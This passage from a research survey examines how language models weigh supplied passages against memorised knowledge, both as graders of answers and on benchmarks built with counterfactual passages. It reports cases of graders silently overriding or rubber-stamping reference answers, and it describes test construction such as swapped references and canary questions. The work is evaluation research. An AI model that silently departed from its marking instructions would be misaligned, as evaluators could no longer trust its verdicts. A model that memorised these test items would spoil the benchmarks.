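| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 15.4 | 39.1 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Among the models without built-in reasoning, the larger Llama did slightly better than the smaller one, the larger Qwen-3 did slightly worse, and the Qwen-2.5 results were mixed. The reasoning versions of Qwen-3 had smaller gaps than the ordinary versions of the same size on every dataset. The larger reasoning version also did much better than the smaller one, with a gap of 13.8 points on SciQ compared with 39.1.

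The two versions of each Qwen-3 model differ both in their post-training and in whether they reason before answering, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference reduced the gap. Writing out some reasoning is not enough by itself, because asking GPT-4o to do so usually made its gap larger. A model trained to reason may be better at following the instruction while it reasons. GPT-5's small gap fits this explanation, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for the result to be much evidence about reasoning.

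GPT-5 did worse when the swapped reference was of a different type, losing 12.2 points on Natural Questions. Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also misjudged false answers that contradicted both its memory and the reference. With different-type swaps, it gave the right verdict on only 78.9% of the false answers even when the reference was true.

The marking prompt may be partly responsible. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's template for its SimpleQA benchmark, which has a third verdict, "not attempted", for an answer that leaves out the information in the reference but doesn't contradict it. "Paris" doesn't exactly contradict "Buffon", so a careful grader could choose "not attempted". If the study counted this as an error, some of GPT-5's loss comes from the scoring and not from its memory.

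### Are the swapped references too absurd?

If an answer key gave "Paris" as the best goalkeeper of 2006, a human examiner would suspect a typing error. It may seem unfair to fault a model for not following such a key, particularly as the template lets it return only a letter, with no way to report a problem.

Lee and colleagues reply that they needed artificial swaps to control the conflict, and that a grader should follow the marking instructions whether or not it agrees with the reference. This answers the charge of unfairness well, because a grader that departs from its instructions when the reference looks odd is unsuitable for a test that uses odd references on purpose. But the reply does not help predict how often graders will fail on references that look normal.

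The plausible swaps do. The table shows how often GPT-4o passed a false answer that matched the false reference.

| Dataset | Random, different type | Random, same type | Plausible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.7% | 26.8% | 71.2% |
| SciQ | 11.4% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| PopQA | 11.5% | 43.3% | 74.4% |
| FreshQA | 10.6% | 34.6% | 79.9% |

Most of GPT-4o's failures with random swaps therefore depended on the reference being absurd. The remaining failure rate is still high for a task that only requires comparing an answer with a reference. On SciQ, GPT-4o rejected about 40% of the answers that matched a plausible false reference. GPT-5 accepted at least 99.6% of such answers on every dataset, but it had written the plausible false references itself, which may have made them easier for it to accept.

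Tested models also tend to follow a false passage if it is believable and answer from memory if it is not. When the passage is obviously false, the reference answer is too, so the grader is also more likely to reject an answer that does follow the passage.

### A grading test with doctored passages

Sun and colleagues tested a grader on answers that a model had actually written in response to doctored passages. Two people with expertise in language processing and GPT-4o each marked 50 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the same marking instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

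κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans, and was 0.90 between the two humans.

That is a small difference on 50 items. If the markers used the three labels about equally often, p_e would be one third, and the two kappa values would mean agreement on about 43 and 47 answers. The margin of error on the 0.79 would be about 0.14 either way. The researchers also tried several marking prompts and chose the one that agreed best with the human markers, which would tend to make the grader look better than it would with an untested prompt.

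Kappa also counts every disagreement, regardless of cause. Sun and colleagues read the disagreements and attribute some of them to memory, giving the toothache answer as their published example. But the grader might have rejected that answer, which recommends putting motor oil on a tooth, only because developers train models to avoid endorsing harmful advice. Testing with a false but harmless passage, such as one that gives the wrong year for a battle, would separate memory from caution about harm.

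The problem was serious enough that Sun and colleagues replaced the grader with multiple-choice questions in their main experiments. They also warn that stronger models may be worse graders, but they tested only GPT-4o as a grader. They base the warning on GPT-5.2's results in answering questions. It had consistent beliefs about more of the questions than any other model, and it lost the most accuracy when it had to ignore a passage and answer from memory.

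That last result counts against the warning. A model that cannot ignore a passage relies too much on the text in front of it, so as a grader it should stick to the reference more closely. GPT-5.2's 31-point loss when it had to answer from an implausible passage would support the warning better. Even so, GPT-5's results in the swapped-reference experiment are direct evidence about grading, and they suggest that a stronger model can follow the reference much more faithfully.

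### When the world changes after training

Outside experiments, a grader's memory and a reference answer often disagree because the facts have changed. The reference may describe an event after the grader's training, or it may be older than the grader's memory.

Reference answers do go out of date. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked the reference answers and the graders' verdicts by hand before deciding why GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed questions about current facts. Of the errors they found in the benchmark's annotations, 76% arose because the answer had changed and another 10% because the source pages no longer supported it. A grader that follows an outdated reference perfectly will reject an up-to-date answer, which raises the separate problem of how to handle wrong answer keys.

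If graders marked answers about recent events from memory, they should disagree with human markers most often about events after their training. The little direct evidence available does not show this. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested whether AI agents notice changes, such as a person's death, that happened after the tested models' training data ends. For each category and type of question, one of the researchers marked 100 answers that the grader had passed and 100 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts, and almost always agreed with it. However, the grader's training data might be newer than the tested models' and include some of these changes.

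*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, reports similar results. A legal expert marked 192 answers that a grader had also marked. Agreement was highest for questions about amendments made after the training cutoff, with a kappa of 0.82, and lowest for questions about the law before an amendment, at 0.70. The grader's knowledge of the current law may have interfered with marking answers about the old law, but with so few answers of each kind, the low figure could also be chance. Agreement varied more with how the tested system had found its information than with the type of question.

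These results fit the FreshQA finding that graders follow false reference answers more often when the fact changes quickly. A model usually has no firm memory of an event it never saw in training, and a new officeholder or an amended statute is a believable answer.

Memory does more harm when the grader has no reference. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives examples in which the small model Qwen3-14B marked answers without one. In one, it accepted that the flag of Chad is a solid green rectangle, then reversed its verdict after a web search showed that the plain green flag had been Libya's. In these examples the grader corrected a confident error when given evidence against it, but the researchers chose them to illustrate retrieval correcting a verdict, so they don't show how often it does.

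### Graders that trust the record too much

Newer graders can also make the opposite mistake and rely on a supplied record when they should question it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, which are published as numbered documents called RFCs. A newer RFC often replaces an older one. The graders had to decide whether an answer cited an RFC that was still in force on a given date.

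Each grader saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the older and the newer document, but no statement that one replaced the other. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from that record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each grader caught.

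| Grader | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The conflict here is between two supplied texts, not between a text and the grader's memory. But the list of replaced RFCs is public, and the graders may well have seen it in training. If so, remembering it did little to help them where the record had gaps.

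Shah and colleagues cite the swapped-reference experiment as a contrary case and suggest that the outcome depends on the task and the form of the signal. Plausibility is one likely difference, since a record could easily describe a document as "in force", while most of the swapped references were absurd. Shah and colleagues' graders are also newer than those in the earlier experiment. A 2026 grader that follows a false reference may be good at comparing answers, or it may just tend to accept what it is given, and a swapped-reference test cannot distinguish the two.

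The graders passed most of the missed citations without comment. In a later run, the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons graders could give for objecting. Gemini then reported the conflict in 14 of the 24 cases, while the other three graders rarely or never did. For Gemini, at least, some of the earlier silence occurred because the reply format had no option for this objection.

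## Should a model follow a passage it believes is false?

FaithEval marks a response wrong if it rejects a passage's claim that wood is magnetic, but a test of resistance to misinformation would mark the same response right. We can't interpret either score without knowing what the test writer wanted the model to do.

### One response, two scores

The choice of answer key, meaning the full set of reference answers, can reverse a ranking. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the answer, and the researchers altered that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to three degrees, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

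The first three columns of figures in the table cover cases where the model remembered the right answer and the document was wrong. The last column covers cases where the document was right and the model remembered a wrong answer.

| Model | Kept the right answer | Adopted the false answer | Gave neither | Used a true document when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
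| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

When the document is wrong, *ClashEval* counts keeping the right answer as success, which puts Claude Opus first. If the same responses were scored for faithfulness, adopting the document's answer would count as success, and GPT-3.5 would rank first and Claude Opus last.

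### The case for following the passage

People often supply a document because it contains something that wasn't in the model's training data, such as this morning's news or the terms of a private contract. If a rule changed last week, the user supplies the new text because it contradicts the version the model memorised. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the memorised version is outdated or the passage is false. The user, who chose the document, can usually judge that better than the model.

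Many tasks also require a model to report accurately what a false text says, which it can do without endorsing the text. Someone who asks for a summary of an alternative history novel doesn't want the history corrected, and a historian who asks for a translation of a forged letter needs the forger's claims left intact.

The case for following the passage is stronger when the model has been explicitly told to do so. A company that tells a model to answer only from the company's documents can check and correct those documents. It can't do the same with the model's memory, so a model that answers from memory whenever the two conflict is hard to supervise.

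This argument is weakest where the user didn't choose the passage, which is the normal situation with web search.

### The case for resisting false text

Wu and colleagues began with the case where the retrieved passage is wrong. Google's AI search summaries had advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved mistaken or satirical pages. An attacker could also plant a false page. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the true dose, and a faithful copy of a wrong one doesn't help them.

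A model could pass a test that only measured resistance to false documents by ignoring every document, so Wu and colleagues also included cases where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. Their accuracy score weights the two situations equally, so a model that always followed the document would score 50%, as would one that always answered from memory. GPT-4o scored 61.5% and Claude Opus 74.3%.

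The models were less likely to adopt an altered answer from a passage if it was far from the truth, or if they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. The researchers used the second pattern to choose between the answers the model gave with and without the passage. They compared the model's confidence in each, adjusted for its generally higher confidence when it had a passage, and kept the answer with the higher adjusted confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.4%. It adopted false answers from passages in about 21% of cases, down from 61%, but kept its own wrong answer in 17% of cases, up from 4%.

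Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the documents are wrong. Let *w* be the share of these conflicts in which the document is wrong and the model's memory is right. The adjustment reduces the number of times GPT-4o picks the wrong source if

(0.61 − 0.21)w > (0.17 − 0.04)(1 − w),

which requires *w* to be above about a quarter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains more errors than ordinary retrieval would produce. In a well-kept collection of company documents, *w* could easily be under a quarter, and a more resistant model would then make more mistakes. Resistance makes more sense for a search of the open web, or where adopting a false answer would do much more harm than rejecting a true one.

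### The case for stating the conflict

Both positions have the model choose between two sources it often can't verify. A third position is that the right source depends on the task, as it does in Sun and colleagues' five tasks, and that the model should mention any conflict that matters.

The best argument for telling the user when a passage conflicts with what the model believes is that the user often knows things the model doesn't, such as who wrote the document and when. If the model replies that the document gives 2013 but that historians date the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, the user can probably settle the matter in seconds. If the model gives only one of the years, the user may never learn about the conflict. Mentioning it usually takes one sentence.

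A model that reported every small discrepancy would be tiresome, though, and the facts it memorised would sometimes be out of date. Current models are also least likely to flag a false claim when it is plausible, which is when the user most needs the warning. And a program that reads only a number or letter from the response will discard any explanation of the discrepancy.

For ordinary conversation, this seems the best of the three policies, but a test still needs a rule for which answer earns the mark.

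### Medical trials of mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested models with evidence that ought to arouse suspicion. They took 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials, and supplied the abstracts or full texts of the trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment as with another. The researchers replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with one of four things:

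- A nonsense word, such as "blirbex".
- A real treatment, usually for a different condition.
- An everyday object, such as a bowling ball.
- A toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or heroin.

The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 altered records. The nine models tested were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, two Llama 3.1 models, two OLMo 3 models, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical version of Qwen. Each model could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

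The models overwhelmingly accepted the evidence when given the altered trials. The study does not measure acceptance directly. The closest measure is how often an answer matched the experts' conclusion about the real treatment, and this hardly changed when a poison or a household object replaced the treatment. This measure understates acceptance, because a model can accept a trial and still misread its statistics. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses gave no indication that anything was odd. A check of 1,600 responses found no refusals.

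Some responses identified the problem but explained it away. For example, one suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Open objections were rare, but one response questioned an article's reliability because cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment.

Mo and colleagues conclude that models "arguably overemphasize" faithfulness and give too little weight to safety. They accept that a model should usually follow the supplied text, and they don't claim to know where the limit should be, but they would like a model to question improbable evidence as a healthcare provider would.

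Models that report the results for "toaster" have a reasonable defence, because the questions are about what the studies found. A word that replaces the treatment's name everywhere also looks like a code name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a medical treatment after about six mentions. Mo and colleagues interpret this as the model losing its knowledge of what a toaster is, but it might equally have worked out how the article was using the word. "Blirbex" could be a new drug, so it has no existing meaning to override.

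The defence doesn't work for one version of the prompt, which told the models to question whether claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if they were not, so "uncertain" is the right answer when the treatment is a bowling ball. Yet swapping the real treatment for a false one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points in every model. This is the study's best evidence that models accept implausible claims too readily.

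This result is also evidence against the idea that current models usually prefer memory. They have surely learned that mustard gas is a poison, and in other experiments models resisted absurd claims most. Long, formal trial reports seem to have overcome that resistance. However, the models' memory contained only a reason to doubt the reports, not a competing answer such as "1620", so the result doesn't show that they would give up a well-memorised fact as easily. Most of the nine models were small, and all date from 2024 or 2025.

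### When the answer key is wrong

A grader faces the same choice when it believes a reference answer is false, and in some benchmarks many reference answers are false. Gema, Leang and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed them and passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions also corrected faults in questions and explanations, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. On the text-only questions where the reviewers changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Some of that rise may be because the reviewers used models' answers to help find faults.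 *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from the same benchmark.

Tests that supply a passage seem to suffer more from unclear questions than from wrong reference answers. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) started with 750 questions from SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP. They discarded 193 as badly written, often because the questions had too many acceptable answers to list, and corrected the reference answer for only 16. They inspected a question only if at least one model had got it wrong, so these figures are minimums.

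Errors also spread when researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the answer key. They found inherited mistakes, some of them in benchmarks that test graders. In one such item, the response keyed as correct claims that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings, so a grader loses a mark for choosing the other response, which is better.

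### What a wrong reference does to a grader

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much graders depend on the reference in *No Free Labels*. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance, and had people mark the responses using carefully checked references. Forty of the questions came from MT-Bench, an older benchmark with references written by GPT-4, and 15 of those references were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

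The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it had to pick the more correct of two responses.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | All questions | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A correct reference mattered most on questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly. On those questions, using its own answer as the reference was worse than using none, because it then compared responses with its own mistake.

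The researchers also edited some references to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the human markers was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. With an unrelated reference from another question, agreement was 0.50, close to the result with no reference.

The 0.21 at least partly reflects graders following their instructions. The human markers had the right references, so a grader that faithfully applied a wrong one was bound to disagree with them. The graders mostly erred by failing correct responses, as the instructions required. GPT-4o did much the same in the swapped-reference experiment, where it rejected most true answers that contradicted a false reference.

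GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference instead. In one case, the reference confused annuities with individual retirement accounts, two ways Americans save for retirement. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and marked the response correct, although the prompt stated that the reference "is always correct".

### Override the key or flag it?

GPT-4o was right about annuities, and there is a good case for what it did. Most tests are meant to measure what a model can do. A grader that fails a model for correctly calculating the area of a triangle defeats that purpose, even if it follows its instructions.

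But a grader can't reliably tell which keys are wrong. In an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined about 1,000 questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer and the key gave a different one. The audit confirmed that the key was wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%, so a grader that always sided with the models would have rejected almost three correct keys for every wrong one. Models that agree against the key can be right more often on other benchmarks. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 94 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong, with at least eight choosing the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys and objected to 59, and a second reviewer upheld those objections, though some of the 59 keys were only ambiguous or outdated.

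Even when a grader is right to override a passage, doing so without reporting it causes problems. Two laboratories that use different graders will unknowingly mark against different answer keys, so their scores won't be comparable. The mistake also stays in the benchmark for the next user to copy. And a grader's corrections will tend to favour models that have memorised the same things. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders passed more wrong responses when the responses were their own.

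GPT-4o's output included an explanation of its objection about annuities, but software that collects only verdicts would have recorded only "correct". Krumdick and colleagues used a better rule, under which human markers note any error in the reference but mark as if it were right. The benchmark's owners can then correct the key for everyone. The physics reviewers reported the 16 errors they found to the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, and the medical audit released its 125 disputed questions, with reasons, for clinicians to review.

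Until the owners decide, an evaluator can report scores with and without the disputed questions. Removing them from the medical test raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Corrections can change a ranking much more than that. In *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after one benchmark was revised.

Flagging also protects tests that use counterfactual passages, where the reference answer is deliberately false. A grader can't distinguish a deliberately false reference from a mistaken one, but in both cases it can grade by the reference and report that the reference may be false.

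### Instructions that leave one correct response

A question such as "When was the Battle of White Mountain?" has two defensible answers if the accompanying passage gives the date as 2013. The test writer can remove the ambiguity by naming the source that decides the answer and saying what to do if that source seems wrong. The table gives possible wordings for four purposes.

| What the test measures | Instruction | Correct response |
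|---|---|---|
| Reading | "What year does the passage give for the battle? Report it even if you think it is wrong. If the passage gives no year, write 'not stated'." | 2013 |
| Resistance to false text | "In what year did the battle take place? The passage may contain errors. Use everything you know and give the true year." | 1620 |
| Disclosure | "Give the year in the passage. Then say whether it conflicts with anything you know." | 2013, with a note that the usual date is 1620 |
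| Grading against a reference of 2013 | "Mark whether the answer matches the reference, even if you think the reference is wrong. Report any suspected error in the separate field, which does not affect the mark." | Pass 2013, fail 1620, and report the suspected error |

The instruction has to be the same for every question in the test, including those with true passages. If the warning about errors appeared only beside altered passages, it would reveal which passages were altered.

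The response format must also include an option for the correct response. MedCounterFact's ordinary prompt defined "uncertain" in terms of imprecise or missing evidence, so it was unclear what a model should choose when the evidence was precise but absurd. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes keeping questions that the supplied patient record can't answer, changing their reference answers to "N/A", and telling models in the prompt that declining to answer is sometimes correct.

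Telling graders to "mark against the reference even if you think it is wrong" is better than telling them, as Krumdick does, that "the reference answer is always correct". A capable grader may recognise that the second statement is false, and it then has no instruction to follow.

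## How can a benchmark separate reading from memory?

Even when clearly told to use the passage, a model can answer correctly from memory if the passage is true. A test of reading therefore needs questions that memory doesn't help answer, or a way to identify the questions where memory helps.

### Removing questions that models can already answer

The easiest method is closed-book filtering: asking every question without the passage and dropping those that models get right. In *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) wrote 1,604 questions about 24 long case files from invented criminal, medical and financial investigations. They asked GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each question without the case file, and dropped it if at least two models answered correctly. This removed 190 questions, or 11.8%.

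Since the cases are invented, the models had no memory of them to draw on. They must have guessed, perhaps with help from clues in the wording. Luck alone could account for many of the 190. If three models guess independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least two are right is

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64, or about 16%.

Lucky guesses would have removed fewer than 16% here, because some questions were in formats that make guessing harder and models could decline to answer. But any filter of this kind discards some sound questions by chance.

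Filtering also makes the remaining questions look safer than they are. In the four-option example, each of the three models would have guessed right on only 17% of the remaining questions, because the filter removed many of its lucky guesses. A new model would still guess right on 25%. An evaluator should therefore check the filtered test with a model that wasn't used in the filtering.

A more serious weakness is that the filter goes out of date. It keeps questions that only one of the three models can answer, and later models will know more. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions from 2021. Its designers wanted questions that models could not answer without the text, but Llama 3.3 70B now gets an F1 score above 26 without it.

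Using recent news only delays the problem of memorised answers. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024 without showing it any articles. It did better on the older quizzes, and its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, although OpenAI gave its training cutoff as December 2023. The drop would presumably come later for a model trained a year later.

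An evaluator can keep every question and record which ones each tested model can answer without the passage, instead of deleting questions for all models. This method takes one extra run per model and never goes out of date.

### Replacing the names

Another approach is to keep the structure of a question but change the names, so that the model has no relevant facts to remember. Liu and colleagues wrote a program called SeedRG that does this automatically:

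1. A language model lists the people, places and other named things in a question and its documents, and how they are related. The result is a graph of the reasoning the question requires.
2. The model replaces each name with an unfamiliar one of the same type, in the question, the answer and the documents.
3. The program extracts the graph again and discards the new question if the structure has changed.
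4. A model tries the new question three times without the documents. If any response contains the right answer, the program discards the question and tries other names.

The question about the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, for example, became one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changed from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh".

The replacement largely stopped models from answering from memory. Without the documents, their accuracy fell to 1–14% on HotpotQA, 6–13% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 14–17% on QASC, where guessing among the eight options would give 12.5%. Asking a language model to write new questions about different things was much less effective. One of its questions was about the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, and models could answer 18–53% of the questions it wrote without the documents.

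But accuracy with the right documents fell too. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 dropped from 84% to 43%. Some fall is inevitable, because the model can no longer add remembered answers to those it finds by reading. The formula for separating reading from memory predicts the size of that fall if the model reads the new documents just as well as the old ones. The table compares the prediction with the result.

| Dataset | Model | Original questions | Predicted for new questions | Actual for new questions |
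|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 84% | 68% | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 89% | 73% |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 74% | 51% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5 | 83% | 59% | 57% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 71% | 57% |
| QASC | GPT-5 | 93% | 76% | 85% |
| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 95% | 86% |
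| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 93% | 92% |

With at most 100 questions per dataset, gaps of several points could be due to chance. The HotpotQA results are harder to attribute to chance, since all three models scored 16 to 25 points lower than predicted.

### Lost knowledge or broken questions?

Memory can help a reader without supplying the whole answer. Suppose a document says that a composer was born in Milan, and the question asks for the country. The reader has to know that Milan is in Italy. If the program replaces Milan with an invented town, the model can no longer use that knowledge, but the question also becomes unanswerable unless the document names the country.

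Other questions may have broken in simpler ways, such as a name that changed in one document but not in another. The program's two checks are automatic, and a graph can keep its shape even if the text no longer supports the answer.

Broken questions can't explain all of GPT-5's errors, though. Claude answered 73% of the same HotpotQA questions correctly, so unless it guessed some of them, at most 27% were unanswerable. GPT-5 got 57% wrong, so at least 30% of the questions were ones it missed but Claude could answer from the same documents.

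Versions that people have checked show much smaller falls. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions on each, and ten invented versions of every article. The invented versions replace numbers and dates as well as names, following rules that keep the text coherent. For example, if a passage lists 9 injured and 5 dead among 14 casualties, the new numbers must also add up. A language model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people spent about 200 hours correcting them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed changes, so a benchmark that skips this step may contain many errors.

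Across nine models, accuracy was only 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points lower on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. But on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, every model did significantly worse, by about 6 to 8 points.

These questions each concern one short article, whereas HotpotQA questions combine facts from several documents. To test this harder kind, Gu and colleagues took connected facts from Wikidata, renamed everything consistently and had a language model write encyclopedia articles from the result. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They then put the real names back to make a parallel set. Without documents, models scored about 20 F1 on the questions with real names and almost 0 on those with invented names. When the models received the necessary documents along with some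 irrelevant ones, they did as well or better with the invented names.

Losing familiar names therefore seems to lower scores by a few points at most when the questions are sound. GPT-5's 25-point shortfall on HotpotQA probably comes mostly from those particular questions, including broken ones and ones that GPT-5 handled differently from Claude. Having people answer the 74 questions from the documents would show how many are broken. Until someone does, the 43% is not a good estimate of how well GPT-5 reads.

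Even a small fall in accuracy isn't necessarily caused by memory of the facts, because unfamiliar names may be harder to keep track of. Tighidet and colleagues found that models were less accurate without familiar names, but only 1% to 3% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented documents repeated the answer from the original article.

Designers who use this method should replace all the names. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of them, accuracy fell until about half the names were new, then partly recovered. A half-changed article contains false claims about real people and places, so it tests both how well a model reads and how it handles contradictions.

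The invented names must also not already exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests whether models identify unfamiliar terms as unfamiliar, builds plausible names from fragments of existing ones and discards any that appear in a very large collection of web text. This check is safer than relying on a language model to judge whether a name is new.

### Inventing the documents

A designer can also write new documents from scratch. Glockner and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 15 fictional news stories, each with ten events, and 1,800 articles about them. To stop the stories from following real events under different names, they had the model propose several incompatible ways for each story to continue and picked one at random.

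They discarded 42.5% of the generated questions because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the facts it was supposed to need. When people checked 350 of the remaining test items, the majority agreed with the reference answer on 94% of them. The filter improves quality, but it also removes any sound question that GPT-4o found too hard.

Models can't answer questions about invented documents from memory, but they can still use clues in the questions. GPT-4 Turbo answered a sample of the four-option questions without seeing the articles. It got 24% right on questions about lengths of time, about the 25% expected from guessing, but 54% on questions that combined two facts. The researchers found no obvious giveaways and suspect that text written by GPT-4o is predictable to a related model. Benchmarks that use invented documents therefore still need a closed-book check.

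Invented names can also affect the search system. When Gu and colleagues had models find the documents with a single search instead of giving them the documents, the models did better with real names than with invented ones. For GPT-5-mini, this advantage was 4 points larger than with no documents. The search found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. Someone testing a complete RAG system on fictional documents could easily mistake these search failures for poor reading, so it helps to report how often the search succeeded.

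Once fictional documents are public, later models can memorise them as easily as real ones. Glockner and colleagues published theirs in encrypted form to keep them out of training data. Companies can avoid the problem by testing with their own unpublished documents, if those have stayed private.

The main limitation of fictional documents is that they don't contradict anything the model has learned. A model might answer every question about Mellow Vibes Harmony correctly and still give the old dose when it reads a revised drug guideline. Good results on fictional documents therefore show that a model can read a passage when it has no memorised answer, but not that it will do so when it has memorised a different one.

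### Questions the documents cannot answer

Another way to detect when a model is answering from memory is to ask something that the documents don't cover and see whether it answers anyway. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls such questions *canaries*. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and uploaded all the documents to three commercial RAG products. For 18 questions, none of the documents turned out to contain the answer. They kept these as canaries and asked every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product.

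| Product | Underlying model | Accuracy when it answered | Declined to answer | Canary trials answered | Canary answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 (22%) | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 (98%) | 33 of 53 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 (17%) | 6 of 9 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but differed greatly in how often they answered without support. An ordinary accuracy score would count the Gemini product's 33 right canary answers as correct, although none came from the documents.

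All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the fewest canaries. They published their records so that others can check the results, and their own product did not come first on their main score. The OpenAI and Gemini products also received a message telling them to rely on the documents and explaining how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's product did not, because its platform doesn't accept such messages. The researchers argue that this put their product at a disadvantage, but it has its own standing instructions, so it's unclear which products the difference favoured.

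Neither problem explains the difference between the OpenAI and Gemini products, which received the same message. That difference is also too large to be due to chance. The difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai is about one canary out of 18, which is too small to be meaningful.

The main score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer or any answer to a canary. On ordinary questions, a system that is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if

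p − 4(1 − p) > 0,

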